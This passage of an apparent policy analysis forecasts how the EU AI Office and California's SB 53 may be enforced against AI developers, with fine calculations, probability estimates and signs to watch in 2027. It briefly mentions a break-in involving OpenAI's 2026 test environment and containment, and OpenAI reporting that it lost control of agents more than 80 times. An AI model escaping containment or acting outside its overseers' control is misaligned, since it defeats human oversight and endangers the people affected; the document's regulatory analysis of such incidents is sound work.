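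Temu is a helpful comparison because its products also disappear quickly. The Commission's testers bought particular chargers and baby toys, and many of those listings had probably gone by the time the Commission fined Temu. The fault lay in how Temu assessed its risks, so nobody concluded that the case was pointless. The measures Temu then had to adopt apply to whatever it sells next.

The law also reduces the advantage of replacing a model quickly. The European Commission's five-year limit for imposing a fine starts only when a continuing or repeated breach stops, so a developer that skipped the same assessment for one model after another would keep postponing that deadline.

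Delay doesn't necessarily reduce the fine either. The ceiling depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, not on what the old model earned. If the hypothetical developer's turnover doubled from $20 billion to $40 billion before the decision, its maximum fine would double to $1.2 billion. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, a two-year delay would reduce the fine's present value by only about 17%.

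The reply has limits, because AI companies also change their practices faster than most. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since the break-in. By 2028, a decision criticising its 2026 test environment might describe an arrangement that no developer still used. The Irish fine on Google in September 2026 similarly concerned conduct from before February 2020. A decision that explained how a developer should prove that its containment works would stay useful longer than one about a particular sandbox. Every developer also needs to know whether the Act covers testing, and an answer to that question would hardly go out of date.

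### Signs to watch in 2027

The clearest early sign of a finding would be the Commission opening proceedings. There is about an 85% chance that it opens them against at least one developer by the end of June 2027. If it does, the chance of a finding by the end of 2028 rises to about 45%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 15%, because even a case that moved as quickly as the DMA cases would then finish in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

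These would raise confidence in the AI Office:

- **It sends preliminary findings within a year of opening a case.** X received its first ones in less than seven months.
- **It orders an evaluation of a model under the AI Act.** This would show developers that it can test their claims as well as ask about them.
- **It acts against a company that didn't cooperate.** If only OpenAI and Anthropic face proceedings, volunteering information will look like a mistake.
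- **It adds many more staff.** A team still below 60 at the end of 2027 would be far short of the 160 that Pour Demain recommended for 2030.

Confidence should fall if developers that had no training-data summary when the August 2026 letters went out still have none a year later and have faced no consequences. The summary requirement is about as easy to enforce as any in the Act. Models released before August 2025 come under the rules in August 2027, and the office should have questions ready for their providers by then. It would also be a bad sign if the Commission accepted commitments that nobody outside the company could check, or if officials postponed a finished decision during trade talks, as the press reported they did with a Google fine in 2025.

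In California, the first evidence should come from Cal OES's annual incident totals and a similar report by the attorney general on employee disclosures. Both are due from January 2027, according to ZwillGen. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, so if Cal OES reports no critical safety incidents for 2026, the definition of a critical safety incident excludes most of the events that matter.

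A low number of employee reports would be harder to interpret. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) notes that a whistleblower who sues over retaliation can win only a court order and legal fees. Employees with valuable jobs may decide that reporting isn't worth the risk, even if their company behaves badly.

These would raise confidence in California's enforcement:

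- **The attorney general brings a claim under SB 53 against a developer whose lapse harmed nobody.** That would show developers that their frameworks bind them even when nothing has gone wrong. If he has brought no SB 53 claim at all by the end of 2027, the chance of a penalty under the law by the end of 2029 drops from 35% to about 20%.
- **His office explains how it reads a disputed framework.** Even a short public letter about OpenAI's February wording would help.
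- **The Legislature widens incident reporting and lets an agency demand documents.** Becerra has promised to move on the state's recommendations in January.

The effect of the OpenAI lawsuit depends on whether the judge lets it proceed. If it proceeds, the state's older laws will look like a real threat to developers that test carelessly. That could also weaken SB 53 in practice, since the attorney general would have less reason to use a law with smaller penalties and definitions that are harder to apply. If the judge dismisses the case, SB 53 will matter much more, and the Legislature will have to decide quickly whether it is strong enough.
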